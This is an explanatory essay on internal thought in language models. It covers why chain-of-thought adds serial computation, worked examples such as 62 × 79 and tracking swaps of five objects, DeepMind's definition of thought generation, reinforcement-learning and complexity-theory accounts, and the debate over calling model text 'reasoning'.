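# Internal thought in AI systems and how to evaluate its quality

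## How a model answers with and without thinking

Internal thought is material that an AI system produces for its own use before it answers or acts, and that can change what it does next. It can be text, pictures, or numbers inside the system that correspond to neither. Developers now train their leading language models to produce a lot of it, often more than the answer the user sees, and they charge for it. Researchers want to know how much it improves the answer and whether anyone can grade it. Both questions depend on what a model computes when it answers immediately, and on what changes when it writes something first.

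### One run through the model

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, sometimes a single digit or punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. QwQ-32B, an open model whose dimensions appear in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), has a vocabulary of 151,643. For every token in the prompt, the model looks up a list of 5,120 numbers, and it passes these lists through 64 layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms every list separately. The lists passed between layers are the model's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for each token in the vocabulary and picks one. This process, from input to new token, is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the end of the text and begins the next pass.

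Models with more parameters (the numbers set during training) do not necessarily have more layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about fifty times as many as QwQ-32B. The model uses 49 billion of them on any one token and has 61 layers, three fewer than QwQ-32B.

Each pass through the model uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is. A longer prompt gives the model more lists of numbers to process in parallel, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of layers still limits how many sequential steps the model can perform in one pass. This argument covers transformers, the design that nearly all current language models share.

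Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit. They break a pass down into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the longest sequence in which each operation has to wait for the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the count is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

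where T is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithm is there because a machine that adds T numbers in pairs needs log₂ T rounds. At 1,024 tokens the formula gives 11,522 steps, and at 131,072 tokens, the model's maximum, it gives 11,662. A text 128 times as long buys about 1% more steps in sequence. For a newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) arrives at 21,235 for a text of 256,000 tokens.

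These are upper bounds on what the architecture allows, and a trained model probably fits far fewer useful steps into a pass. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, on chains of steps that each required retrieving a value and combining it with a running result. When the models had to answer directly, they failed at chains of more than about six steps.

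### 62 × 79, two ways

Suppose a model that writes each digit as its own token is asked for the product of 62 and 79, which is 4898. If it answers immediately, it must produce the "4" at the end of a single pass over the question, and any multiplying and carrying has to happen in the hidden state during that pass. The digits 8, 9 and 8 then take one more pass each. In those passes the model can read the digits it has already written, but the text contains no partial products it could use.

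The model also has to work in an awkward order. People who multiply on paper start from the last digit and carry leftwards, while the model has to start from the left. A rough estimate (60 × 80 = 4800) gives the first digit and 2 × 9 = 18 gives the last, but the middle digits depend on the carries. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of how these systems work, reports a model that gave 299 × 89 as 26911 instead of 26611, and 378 × 64 as 24072 instead of 24192. Both answers begin and end correctly but are wrong in the middle. With a worked method in its prompt, the same model got all three test products right, compared with one of three without it. Three products are weak evidence, but *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier work with consistent results, in which accuracy drops quickly as the numbers get longer and the carries build up.

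Now let the model write its steps. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) includes this very product, set out as long multiplication. Without the column layout, the working is:

```
9 × 62 = 558
70 × 62 = 4340
558 + 4340 = 4898
```

The first line requires only one small product. By the third line, 558 and 4340 are part of the text, and the model reads them as it reads the question. At one token per character, not counting spaces and line breaks, 27 tokens come before the first digit of the answer, so that digit comes out of the 28th pass instead of the first. In a model with 64 layers, information can therefore go through as many as 28 × 64 = 1,792 layers before the answer. Many of those passes only produce a "×" or an "=", so the useful gain is less than 28-fold. Still, the model can write more lines for a longer multiplication, even though its number of layers is fixed.

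A model that reads back what it has written also carries its mistakes forward. In that experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote both partial products correctly but added them incorrectly to get 4858, which it then gave as its final answer. After further training it wrote 4898.

A strong model may not need the steps for numbers this small. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made models answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, got 90.6% of four-digit products right when its prompt included ten solved examples, but it scored close to zero on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations.

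He and colleagues provide a cleaner demonstration. They trained small transformers, most with four layers, on a task with a known limit. The input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, and the model must combine them into one. Models that wrote down the running result after each item solved lists of every length tested, from 8 items to 128. When the researchers erased those written results just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, or one in sixty. Models that had learned to answer without writing anything solved only short lists, though extra layers let them solve somewhat longer ones.

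The same researchers erased the written reasoning of open reasoning models on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret because nobody knows how much of such a test a model could solve in a single pass, and a model always trained to write its reasoning before the answer may do badly without it for that reason alone.

### Chains of thought, reasoning models and effort

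The three lines of working above are a chain of thought (CoT): text that a model writes for its own use before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) puts the difference in terms of probability. Call the question x, the written steps z and the answer y. A model that answers at once draws y from P(y | x). A model that writes a chain of thought follows

P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

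which means that it produces the steps from the question, and then the answer from the question and the steps together. The title compares a number such as 558 to a variable in a program, which holds a value until a later line needs it. The technique began as a way of wording prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) credits Wei and colleagues with showing in 2022 that the right prompt gets a model to work through intermediate steps, and Kojima and colleagues with finding, the same year, that the sentence "Let's think step by step" was enough to improve results significantly. A theoretical explanation followed from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Transformers that answer immediately cannot solve certain simple-looking problems, such as whether two points in a network are connected. Intermediate tokens extend what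 they can solve, and how far depends on how many tokens they write.

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a useful chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that succeed, so the model no longer needs a special prompt to start reasoning. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a multiplication experiment with a model that had seen worked steps in only a quarter of its earlier examples. Once reinforcement learning began, its accuracy on five-digit numbers rose rapidly and its responses grew longer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models' chains of thought can range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. OpenAI bills customers for these tokens without showing them. In a sample bill in Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* documentation, 312 of the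 348 output tokens are thinking. Google gives customers a summary and an encrypted record, according to its *Gemini thinking* page. Outsiders who want to judge these models' thoughts can usually see at most a summary of them.

Customers can also choose how much thinking to pay for. Thinking is a form of test-time compute, the computation a system uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used in training. A thinking budget sets the amount in tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tested its open model, in which thinking can be switched on or off for each request, with a budget of 32,768 tokens. Effort levels are less exact. OpenAI's run from "none" to "max", and Anthropic's *Effort* page describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Anthropic's model Claude skips thinking on simple tasks and still thinks about difficult ones, but less. A separate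 limit caps the total output. In *Exstill* (2026), raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 multiplied its output tokens by about 2.5 and raised its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%.

Some recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, do not allow thinking to be switched off. Others do, but *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models often reason in the visible answer instead. This happened least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones. Google Cloud warns customers that something similar can happen when the thinking budget is set to zero. Comparing a model's scores with thinking on and off may therefore understate how much written reasoning contributes, unless someone checks that the "off" answers contain no reasoning.

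### DeepMind's definition of thought generation

Written working is one form of a broader ability that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2026) calls thought generation. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) To compare AI systems with people, the paper divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and lists the abilities that belong to each. It lists thought generation under "Generation", along with generating text, audio and actions. A system has this ability if it can produce "internal thoughts which can be used to guide decisions". The thoughts could be in language, in images akin to human visual imagination, or in something more abstract. A chain of thought is the plainest example of thought in language.

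Thought generation is a slightly odd fit under generation. Burnell and colleagues describe generation as execution, separate from deciding what to produce, yet they define thoughts as serving to guide decisions. The partial products of 62 × 79 would fit just as well under working memory, which they illustrate with a person doing intermediate calculations while solving a problem. Anyone building a test of thought generation would have to work out what it measures that a test of working memory or reasoning does not.

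They acknowledge that thoughts are internal by definition and "may be difficult or impossible to evaluate", but they still want people to try. Conscious thought is critical to human problem solving, and there is substantial evidence that thinking helps AI systems too, so they expect that examining the "features and quality" of a system's thoughts "will almost certainly be enlightening".

The definition of thought generation does not come with a test. DeepMind's general procedure is to give a system private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a broad sample of adults, and see where the system ranks among them. This procedure grades what a system accomplishes, not how it does so, and thoughts are part of how. DeepMind also did not ask outsiders for a test of thought generation. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 competition for new tests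 of the five abilities where they saw the largest shortage: learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and monitoring of its own cognitive processes), attention, executive functions and social cognition.

So the ability has a definition but no measure. Measuring it requires finding out whether a system's thoughts improve its decisions and how to tell good thoughts from bad ones.

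## What counts as an internal thought

Under DeepMind's definition, thoughts are internal and a system can use them to guide decisions. This can be expanded into four conditions for judging whether a piece of text or set of numbers qualifies. The system must produce the material itself. The material must not act on the world directly. It must have content, meaning it stands for something, such as a quantity, a plan or a position on a board. The system must also be able to use it when making a later choice.

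The line "70 × 62 = 4340" from the multiplication of 62 and 79 meets all four. If a user types the same line into the prompt, the model can use it just as well, but the thought is the user's. A line that the model writes and then ignores is still a thought, though a useless one, because it was available. Wrong lines count too. In *Thinking and Reasoning*, Holyoak and Morrison (2021) likewise say that people's thinking does not have to be rational or clever to count.

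Content is the condition most open to dispute. Suppose a model answers better when it first writes a row of dots, because each dot gives it another pass through its layers. The dots don't represent anything, so they are not thoughts, but the hidden states the model computes while writing them might be.

### Thinking as an action

*ReAct* (2022), which describes a way of prompting language models to alternate between reasoning and acting, treats a thought as a special kind of action. The model picks a thought from the space of language, and the thought "does not affect the external environment", so the environment returns no feedback. Hanna and Corrado (2025) formalized a similar idea mathematically in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*.

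They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent in a state s takes an action a, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks each reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and the value v of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there. A "thought MDP" adds a thought state τ and a second set of actions that change only τ. At each step the agent looks at s and τ and picks one action of either kind:

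```
environment action a:   s changes   τ stays     reward r(s, a)
thought action c:       s stays     τ changes   reward 0
```

For a language model, s is the question plus the part of the answer the model has written so far. The thought state τ is all the other text it has written, which does not affect the response's grade.

A thought action earns no reward and delays every later one, so a perfect agent would never take one. Suppose the best policy took k thought actions in some state before it acted. Its value there would be γᵏ times the value of the thought state from which it finally acts. It could have avoided this discount by taking the same action immediately, so it was not the best policy. With γ = 0.9, removing three thought actions would raise the value by 37%.

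Thinking can still pay for an agent whose policy has flaws. When reinforcement learning improves the policy step by step, it will choose a thought that leads from τ to τ′ only if

γ × v(s, τ′) > the value of every action the agent could take at once

With γ = 0.9, thinking is worthwhile only if the agent's expected return after the thought is more than a ninth higher than the best it can get without thinking. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten squares and a reward at the right-hand end. The agent always walks left in one thought state and right in the other, so if it starts in the wrong one, it never reaches the reward. After one round of improvement, it switches its thought state first and then walks to the goal, using a skill it already had. After four rounds, it walks straight there when the goal is close but still switches first when the goal is far away. After ten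 rounds, it has learned to walk to the goal directly and no longer thinks.

Language models may never reach that last stage. Hanna and Corrado assume in their proof that an agent can learn the right action for each state separately, but a model with a fixed number of layers cannot fit every computation into one pass. Such a model may still need to think no matter how long it is trained. They leave agents of limited capacity to later work. They also assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for text and board games but not for a car in traffic.

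To test whether a change of thought state helps language models, researchers gave eleven open models sums of five four-digit numbers. When the models had to give the total at once, none got more than 7.2% right. When the prompt also contained the running totals, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. But the researchers had supplied those totals, and the last one left only one addition to do. The experiment shows that these models answer better from a better thought state, but it does not test whether they can reach one by themselves.

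The other experiment used no language. An agent on a five-by-five grid could move or output a letter, and the letters had no effect on the grid. It first learned to imitate an agent that either output A and went to the bottom right corner, or output B and went to the top left. It then had to visit both corners in that order to earn a reward. The trained agent output A, went to the bottom right, output B and went to the top left. The letters have content because training had tied each one to a destination.

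An otherwise identical agent that could not use the letters learned the task much more slowly. It used its own movements as cues instead. After taking two or three steps down, it tended to keep going towards the bottom right, much as it would have after the letter A. An ordinary move can therefore serve the same function as a thought, although it also changes the agent's environment.

### Computation, perception, memory and output

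Every program computes intermediate values that affect its result. If they all counted as thoughts, "thought" would just mean computation, but the content condition excludes most of them. When a model answers 62 × 79 immediately, thousands of numbers change from layer to layer. If some of them stand for 4340, the product of 62 and 70, and later layers use them that way, the model has had a thought in its hidden state. If nobody can find anything the numbers stand for, there is no reason to call them more than computation. Hanna and Corrado define thought more narrowly. In their model, a thought is something the policy selects, while the computation inside a pass is the policy running, so an immediate answer involves no thinking. DeepMind's definition is broader, since it allows thoughts in "a more abstract form".

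Perception changes a system's internal state in response to new input, while thought changes it as the input stays the same, as s does in the thought MDP. A model is perceiving when it encodes a photograph of a street, and thinking when it then writes that the car on the left will have to brake. Burnell and colleagues count even the conversion of text into tokens as perception, a form that people do not have.

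Memory keeps what perception and thought produce. Some older systems had actions for recording what the agent would soon be unable to see. Hanna and Corrado's agent always sees everything relevant, so its thoughts only change what it will do. A chain of thought usually serves as both thought and memory. For example, the model works out 4340 by thinking, then keeps it in the text as memory until the final addition.

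Whether text counts as thought or delivered output depends on what happens to it. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, learned to put its reasoning between two markers, and the program that checked its answers during training ignored everything between them. The same working would be part of the answer in an exam where the teacher gives marks for method. If a training method rewards each written step, the steps become actions under Hanna and Corrado's definition, so graded steps remain thoughts only if the grade has no effect on the reward.

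Whether something counts as a thought depends on which decision is being considered. An explanation that a model gives after its answer can't have guided that answer. It may correctly describe how the model reached the answer, or it may be a plausible reconstruction. But if the model then reads the explanation, spots a mistake and changes its answer, the explanation has served as a thought for the second decision.

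### Hard cases

A chess program builds a tree of possible continuations, scores the positions in it and picks a move. No piece moves while it searches, each branch stands for a position that could arise, and the scores determine the move. The tree meets all four conditions. It also fits Holyoak and Morrison's definition of thinking, "the systematic transformation of mental representations of knowledge" to describe actual or possible states of the world, if a program's data can count as a mental representation. In the thought MDP, though, the agent chooses when to think and when to act, while most such programs search for as long as they are allowed. Anyone who finds it absurd that a decades-old chess program had thoughts could add this choice as a fifth condition, which DeepMind's definition does not include.

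Notes files are harder to classify. An agent that works for hours may write notes to a file and reread them once the earlier text no longer fits into its input. Writing a file changes a disk, so strictly speaking it acts on the world. But if only the agent reads the file, the change matters only through the agent's later choices, and the file works like part of its chain of thought. If a colleague reads it too, the file is both part of the agent's thought and a message to the colleague.

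Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, are stricter. They hold that a system really continues its earlier work only if the system itself carries forward what it produced, so reading back its own notes does not qualify. They apply a looser standard to living things. Their biological examples of work carried on over time include trails that build up, and they describe the slime that a slime mould leaves behind, and later avoids, as a form of memory stored in its environment. It is hard to see why slime should count when a notes file does not.

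A model can also reason in the comments of a program. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) trains a model to write a short strategy in words and do the rest of its reasoning in Python. In one example, the model notes that a + b + ab = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, then writes several programs to search for the answer and check it, using words only in the comments. Python ignores the comments, but the model reads them with the rest of its output, so they can guide its next attempt. These comments are thoughts, though in a program written for a customer they would also be part of the product.

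The programs themselves are tool calls, since the model sends them to an interpreter and receives the result. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) separates tool calls from a model's internal text because a call commits the model to something outside itself and may be impossible to reverse. That is true of sending an email or making a bank transfer, but a calculation in an isolated interpreter leaves nothing behind except its result. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, which would make the interpreter part of the system and the calculation internal to it.

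*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a model in the ReAct set-up can issue a "think" command, to which the environment replies "OK". Although the command has the form of an action, it counts as an internal thought because it has no outside effect and the reply carries no information about the task.

Whether a message between two copies of a model counts as a thought depends on whose decision is being evaluated. If each copy is treated as a system, the message is output from one and input to the other. If the pair is treated as one system, the message stays inside it and can guide what the pair does next, so it is a thought. Having the same parameters does not make the copies one system, because copies given different text will make different choices. A single model can also produce both thoughts and messages to others. *ReSpAct*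 (2024) lets a model use language both to reason privately and to talk to the user, so one sentence may be a thought and the next a clarifying question that changes what the user does.

A summary shown to the user is normally output, because a system writes it for a reader and the answer does not depend on it. This is less obvious when the summary sounds like thinking. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) prompts a model to turn the reasoning so far into one sentence of at most ten words that sounds like "a partially formed spoken thought". This model also receives the final response and must not contradict it, so the listener hears what seems to be unfinished reasoning when the answer already exists. A summary can become a thought later, for example if a system deletes its long reasoning and continues from the summary alone.

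### The dispute over the word

In the 2022 paper that made "chain of thought" a technical term, Wei and colleagues left open whether a network that writes one is actually reasoning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that their title nevertheless states that it is, and that reports on major models adopted the vocabulary.

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling a model's intermediate text thinking. They accept that the text improves accuracy, which they call "beyond dispute". They ask whether it leads to the answer in any way that a reader could follow and check, not whether it resembles human reasoning. They see little evidence that it does, partly because models trained on corrupted reasoning can still answer well. They argue that people see "hmm" and "aha" in the text and assume that these words mark the same events as in a person. In one of their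 studies, people who could not check the answers themselves accepted more wrong answers when they also saw the intermediate text or a summary of it. They also warn that insisting on readable text may reduce accuracy, as happened when DeepSeek trained a model to keep its reasoning in readable English.

Their own account of why the text helps is closer to Hanna and Corrado's than their title suggests. They propose, as a speculation, that the model learns to add to its own prompt whatever makes a correct answer more likely:

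P(correct | task + added text) > P(correct | task)

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and delay carries no penalty, these probabilities are the values of two thought states, and the inequality becomes v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ). On both accounts, the text puts the model in a better position to answer. They differ over content, that is, over whether "4340" helps because it stands for a partial product or because text of that kind happens to precede correct answers. The reason may vary from line to line, so the objection is grounds for testing for content rather than assuming it is absent.

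Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, goes further and proposes replacing "reasoning" with "inference". Common definitions of reasoning require logic and system. A language model only maps a text to probabilities for the next token, and nothing in its training forces the mapping to respect logic. Højer suggests a measure. Take a text x, rewrite it as t(x) without changing its logic, and compare the model's predictions:

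distance between P(next token | x) and P(next token | t(x)) ≤ ε

A perfectly consistent model would have ε = 0. Existing models often violate this consistency, and checking for it is a useful test of reliability. The argument from the mapping is weaker, because the mathematical description it relies on does not distinguish systems that follow logic from those that do not. For example, a program that checks mathematical proofs on an ordinary computer also moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule, so the same description fits it, with every probability equal to 0 or 1.

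Højer's objection is also about reasoning, which is a narrower term than thought, so text that falls short of reasoning can still count as thought. Holyoak and Morrison report a 1989 study by Rips and Conrad in which college students judged how terms for mental activities relate. The students treated reasoning as a kind of thinking, and thinking as the most general term.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend using even the stronger word "reasoning" for models that imitate thinking out loud. Such a model can test and correct the steps it has written, which lets it solve problems that it could not solve otherwise. They consider this simulation one form of reasoning, though a brittle one, because the model lacks common sense and any grounding in experience. They reject the comparison of such models to parrots, arguing that a parrot learns nothing from its own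 utterances.

DeepMind's framework defines abilities by what a system accomplishes, which seems to avoid the dispute, but its entries on thought generation and reasoning require evidence about how a system works. Burnell and colleagues take the idea of defining abilities this way from the vision scientist David Marr, whose example, as Holyoak and Morrison retell it, was a cash register. At the most abstract level, the register adds prices. Whether it adds in decimal or binary, and from the left or the right, is a separate question, and so is whether it is made of gears or electronics. Thought generation does not fit on the abstract level, because two systems can give the same answers when only one of them produces thoughts. Burnell and colleagues make a similar exception for reasoning, writing that "automatic pattern matching" would not normally count.

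Richardson and colleagues treat such evidence as the only criterion. They hold that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that finished work is only a trace of that process. They call systems "weakly equivalent" if their outputs match, and "strongly equivalent" to the extent that they share seven features of process: trying and revising, returning to the work over time, staying with uncertainty, responding to the material, judging which problems are worth solving, answering to other people, and being changed by the work. Strong equivalence does not require the same algorithm or architecture, since brains and language models will never share those. In the audit they propose, a solver could score higher than one with a better answer if it went through more of the process.

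This standard is too demanding for a single thought. A line such as "9 × 62 = 558" shows almost none of the seven features but still works as a step in a calculation. Their distinction between carrying out a process and displaying it is more useful here. By their assessment, reasoning models try things and revise them on tasks hard enough to need the written steps, but on easier tasks they only produce text that looks like this process. The same kind of sentence could therefore help produce one answer and contribute nothing to another.

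### Whether a thought has to be conscious

Burnell and colleagues support evaluating thoughts by citing the importance of conscious thought in people and evidence for "its value in AI systems". Read literally, "its" refers to conscious thought, but the works they cite, from Google and OpenAI, are about models that reason before answering. Better results from this reasoning do not show that a model is conscious.

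Extending the argument from people to machines therefore requires another premise, that whatever makes conscious thought useful to people is also present in machine thought. This is plausible, because conscious thinking in people usually proceeds in steps and holds intermediate results, and people can often put it into words. Any of these features might explain why it is useful, even if awareness contributes nothing, and a chain of thought has all of them. But the evidence from AI does not depend on the comparison with people. One can accept that writing down running results helped He and colleagues' four-layer transformers without supposing that the transformers were conscious.

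Psychology does not require it either. For its definition of thought generation, DeepMind cites a 1993 review of research on human thinking by Keith Holyoak and Barbara Spellman. In their later chapter, Holyoak and Morrison do not claim that thinking requires "a human, or even a sentient being", and they note that some mental activities closely resemble thinking except that they are implicit.

Consciousness matters to some claims about machine thought. A system would have to be conscious to experience its own thinking, or for a distressing chain of thought to be an experience of distress. To report its thoughts accurately, a system needs access to them, which may or may not involve experience. Researchers can leave these questions open and still investigate whether a thought improves a decision, whether its content is correct and whether the system used it. If consciousness were a condition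 for thought, researchers would have to establish that a system was conscious before they could test it for thought generation, and none of the tasks in DeepMind's procedure would establish that.

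## Thought in words

Text is the easiest form of machine thought to study, because researchers can read, erase and edit it. The model that multiplied 62 by 79 used text to store partial results. A puzzle about five objects shows more precisely what text adds, because each step takes the same small amount of work and the number of steps can grow without limit.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

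Five objects, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the objects in two of the places, then in another two, and so on, and the model has to give the final order. With six swaps, a model that writes the order after each one produces this:

```
start                A B C D E
swap places 1, 2     B A C D E
swap places 2, 4     B D C A E
swap places 3, 5     B D E A C
swap places 1, 4     A D E B C
swap places 2, 3     A E D B C
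swap places 4, 5     A E D C B
```

The model needs only the line above and one swap to write each line, because it just copies the five letters and exchanges two of them. The thousandth line takes no more work than the first, so a few layers are enough however long the list gets.

A model that answers immediately has no such lines to read. It could find the object that ends up in place 3 by tracing the swaps backwards. The fifth swap brought the object there from place 2, the second swap had brought it to place 2 from place 4, and D started in place 4. Each lookup depends on the one before. A faster way is to combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those, and so on. Six swaps take three rounds and a thousand take ten. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

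Writing results down gets around this, as it did in the multiplication, because the results then pass through the layers again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the chain of thought is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones.

He and colleagues measured how many rearrangements their small transformers could track without this route. A model with two layers tracked up to about 8, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110, so doubling the layers roughly quadrupled the number. The researchers also trained models to write the running result only at intervals instead of after every rearrangement, and these never did better than chance. They probably failed to learn the task rather than having too few layers, since a four-layer model could combine about 30 rearrangements in one pass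 when its training covered every running result.

Full-sized language models do not always use the depth they have either. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to combine two rearrangements of five items. It got 96 of 100 right with written steps but only 3 of 100 without visible reasoning, when it usually copied the latest rearrangement as its answer. Combining two rearrangements is a single operation, which should fit into one pass. Lee notes that a limit on arbitrarily long inputs does not explain errors on inputs this short.

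Lee also wrote documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all five of the longest documents by reasoning alone. Its median chain of thought had 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, about 30 tokens per swap at both lengths. Three other models solved none of the five, and a fourth always hit its output limit of 32,768 tokens before it could answer. Lee then asked models only to list who had swapped with whom, and let a small program combine the swaps. Seven models, including the four that had solved none of the longest documents alone, solved every document this way. They could read each swap easily, but the four had been unable to combine hundreds of them. Two much smaller models, with 4 billion parameters each, solved only three of the five longest documents, although each misread only one or two of about 5,000 swaps.

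Writing more steps also gives a model more chances to fail, unless it notices and repairs its mistakes. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and errors are independent, a thousand steps will all be right only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

### What written steps add in theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal apply it to transformers with a fixed number of layers. For an input of n tokens, the numbers in these models have a precision of about log n bits, just enough to represent a position in the text. If such a model answers immediately, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰.

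A problem is in TC⁰ if networks of simple gates can solve it with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can read any number of inputs at once. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets the network count. TC⁰ is a small class, but it contains the multiplication of whole numbers, so the theory does not rule out a transformer that multiplies very long numbers in a single pass. When models get long products wrong without written steps, the cause must be their size or what they learned. TC⁰ is also only an upper bound, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that transformers of fixed precision cannot solve everything in it.

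The five-object puzzle seems to lie outside TC⁰. It is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows depth to grow with the logarithm of n, as it does when swaps are combined in pairs. If a fixed depth were enough to solve the puzzle for lists of every length, the two classes would be the same. Theorists generally believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal then asked how the answer changes with the number of tokens the model may write first.

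| Written steps for input length n | Steps if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | At most L, the problems that need working memory of about log n |
| About n | 1,000 | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five-object puzzle |
| Any power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

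A short chain of thought adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve, but about n² steps are enough to decide whether a directed network connects two points.

One half of the last result is simple. A single pass takes polynomial time, so a polynomial number of passes does too, and no such model can solve problems outside P. For the other half, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps. Before each new token, it must retrieve the symbol last written in the current cell, so it looks up the most recent token that records a write to that cell.

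This is harder than it sounds, because the layers that look back over the text compute averages, not sums. At step i, the model gets the tape position divided by i, so position 3 appears as 3/6 at step 6 and as 3/9 at step 9. The solution is to pair this value with 1/i and rescale the result:

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²)

The pairs (3/6, 1/6) and (3/9, 1/9) both give φ(3, 1). To compare two positions, the model multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The total is 1 if the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

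But the gap can be tiny. For positions 3 and 2 the total is 0.99, while for positions 100 and 101 it is only about five billionths below 1. The proof can use such small gaps because it assumes an idealized form of attention (the operation that retrieves information from earlier text), which gives equal weight to the best matches and none to anything else. Attention in real models spreads its weight smoothly and would have difficulty distinguishing such positions. The proof also assumes a slightly generalized way of rescaling the hidden state, and that a token cannot attend to itself. The upper limits in the table don't depend on any of these assumptions. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large model "likely intractable in practice".

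Two other groups reached similar conclusions by different methods. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations if they write out the usual steps. To answer directly with a fixed number of layers, a model would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's length, again unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that if a circuit with T gates solves a problem, a transformer can solve it in about T steps by writing down the value of each gate in turn. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so transformers can also solve every problem in P this way in a polynomial number of steps.

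### Whether the assumptions still hold

In 2026, AI systems settled several long-standing conjectures about what computers can do efficiently. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. None of the results above depend on that hypothesis. They assume that TC⁰ is different from NC¹ and, for harder problems such as connections in a network, that other complexity classes differ in similar ways.

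The first of these was still a conjecture when Lee relied on it on 18 November 2026. A proof does not seem close, at least by known methods. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a major open problem to prove that, for some problem, TC⁰ circuits only two gates deep need more than polynomial size.

Five days after Lee's paper, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about computing with only addition and multiplication. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, which concern logic gates. P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Settling it might not help here, because P and NP could differ even if TC⁰ and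 NC¹ were the same.

Experts have not lost much confidence in such separations. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%. Still, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also a standard conjecture before an algorithm refuted it.

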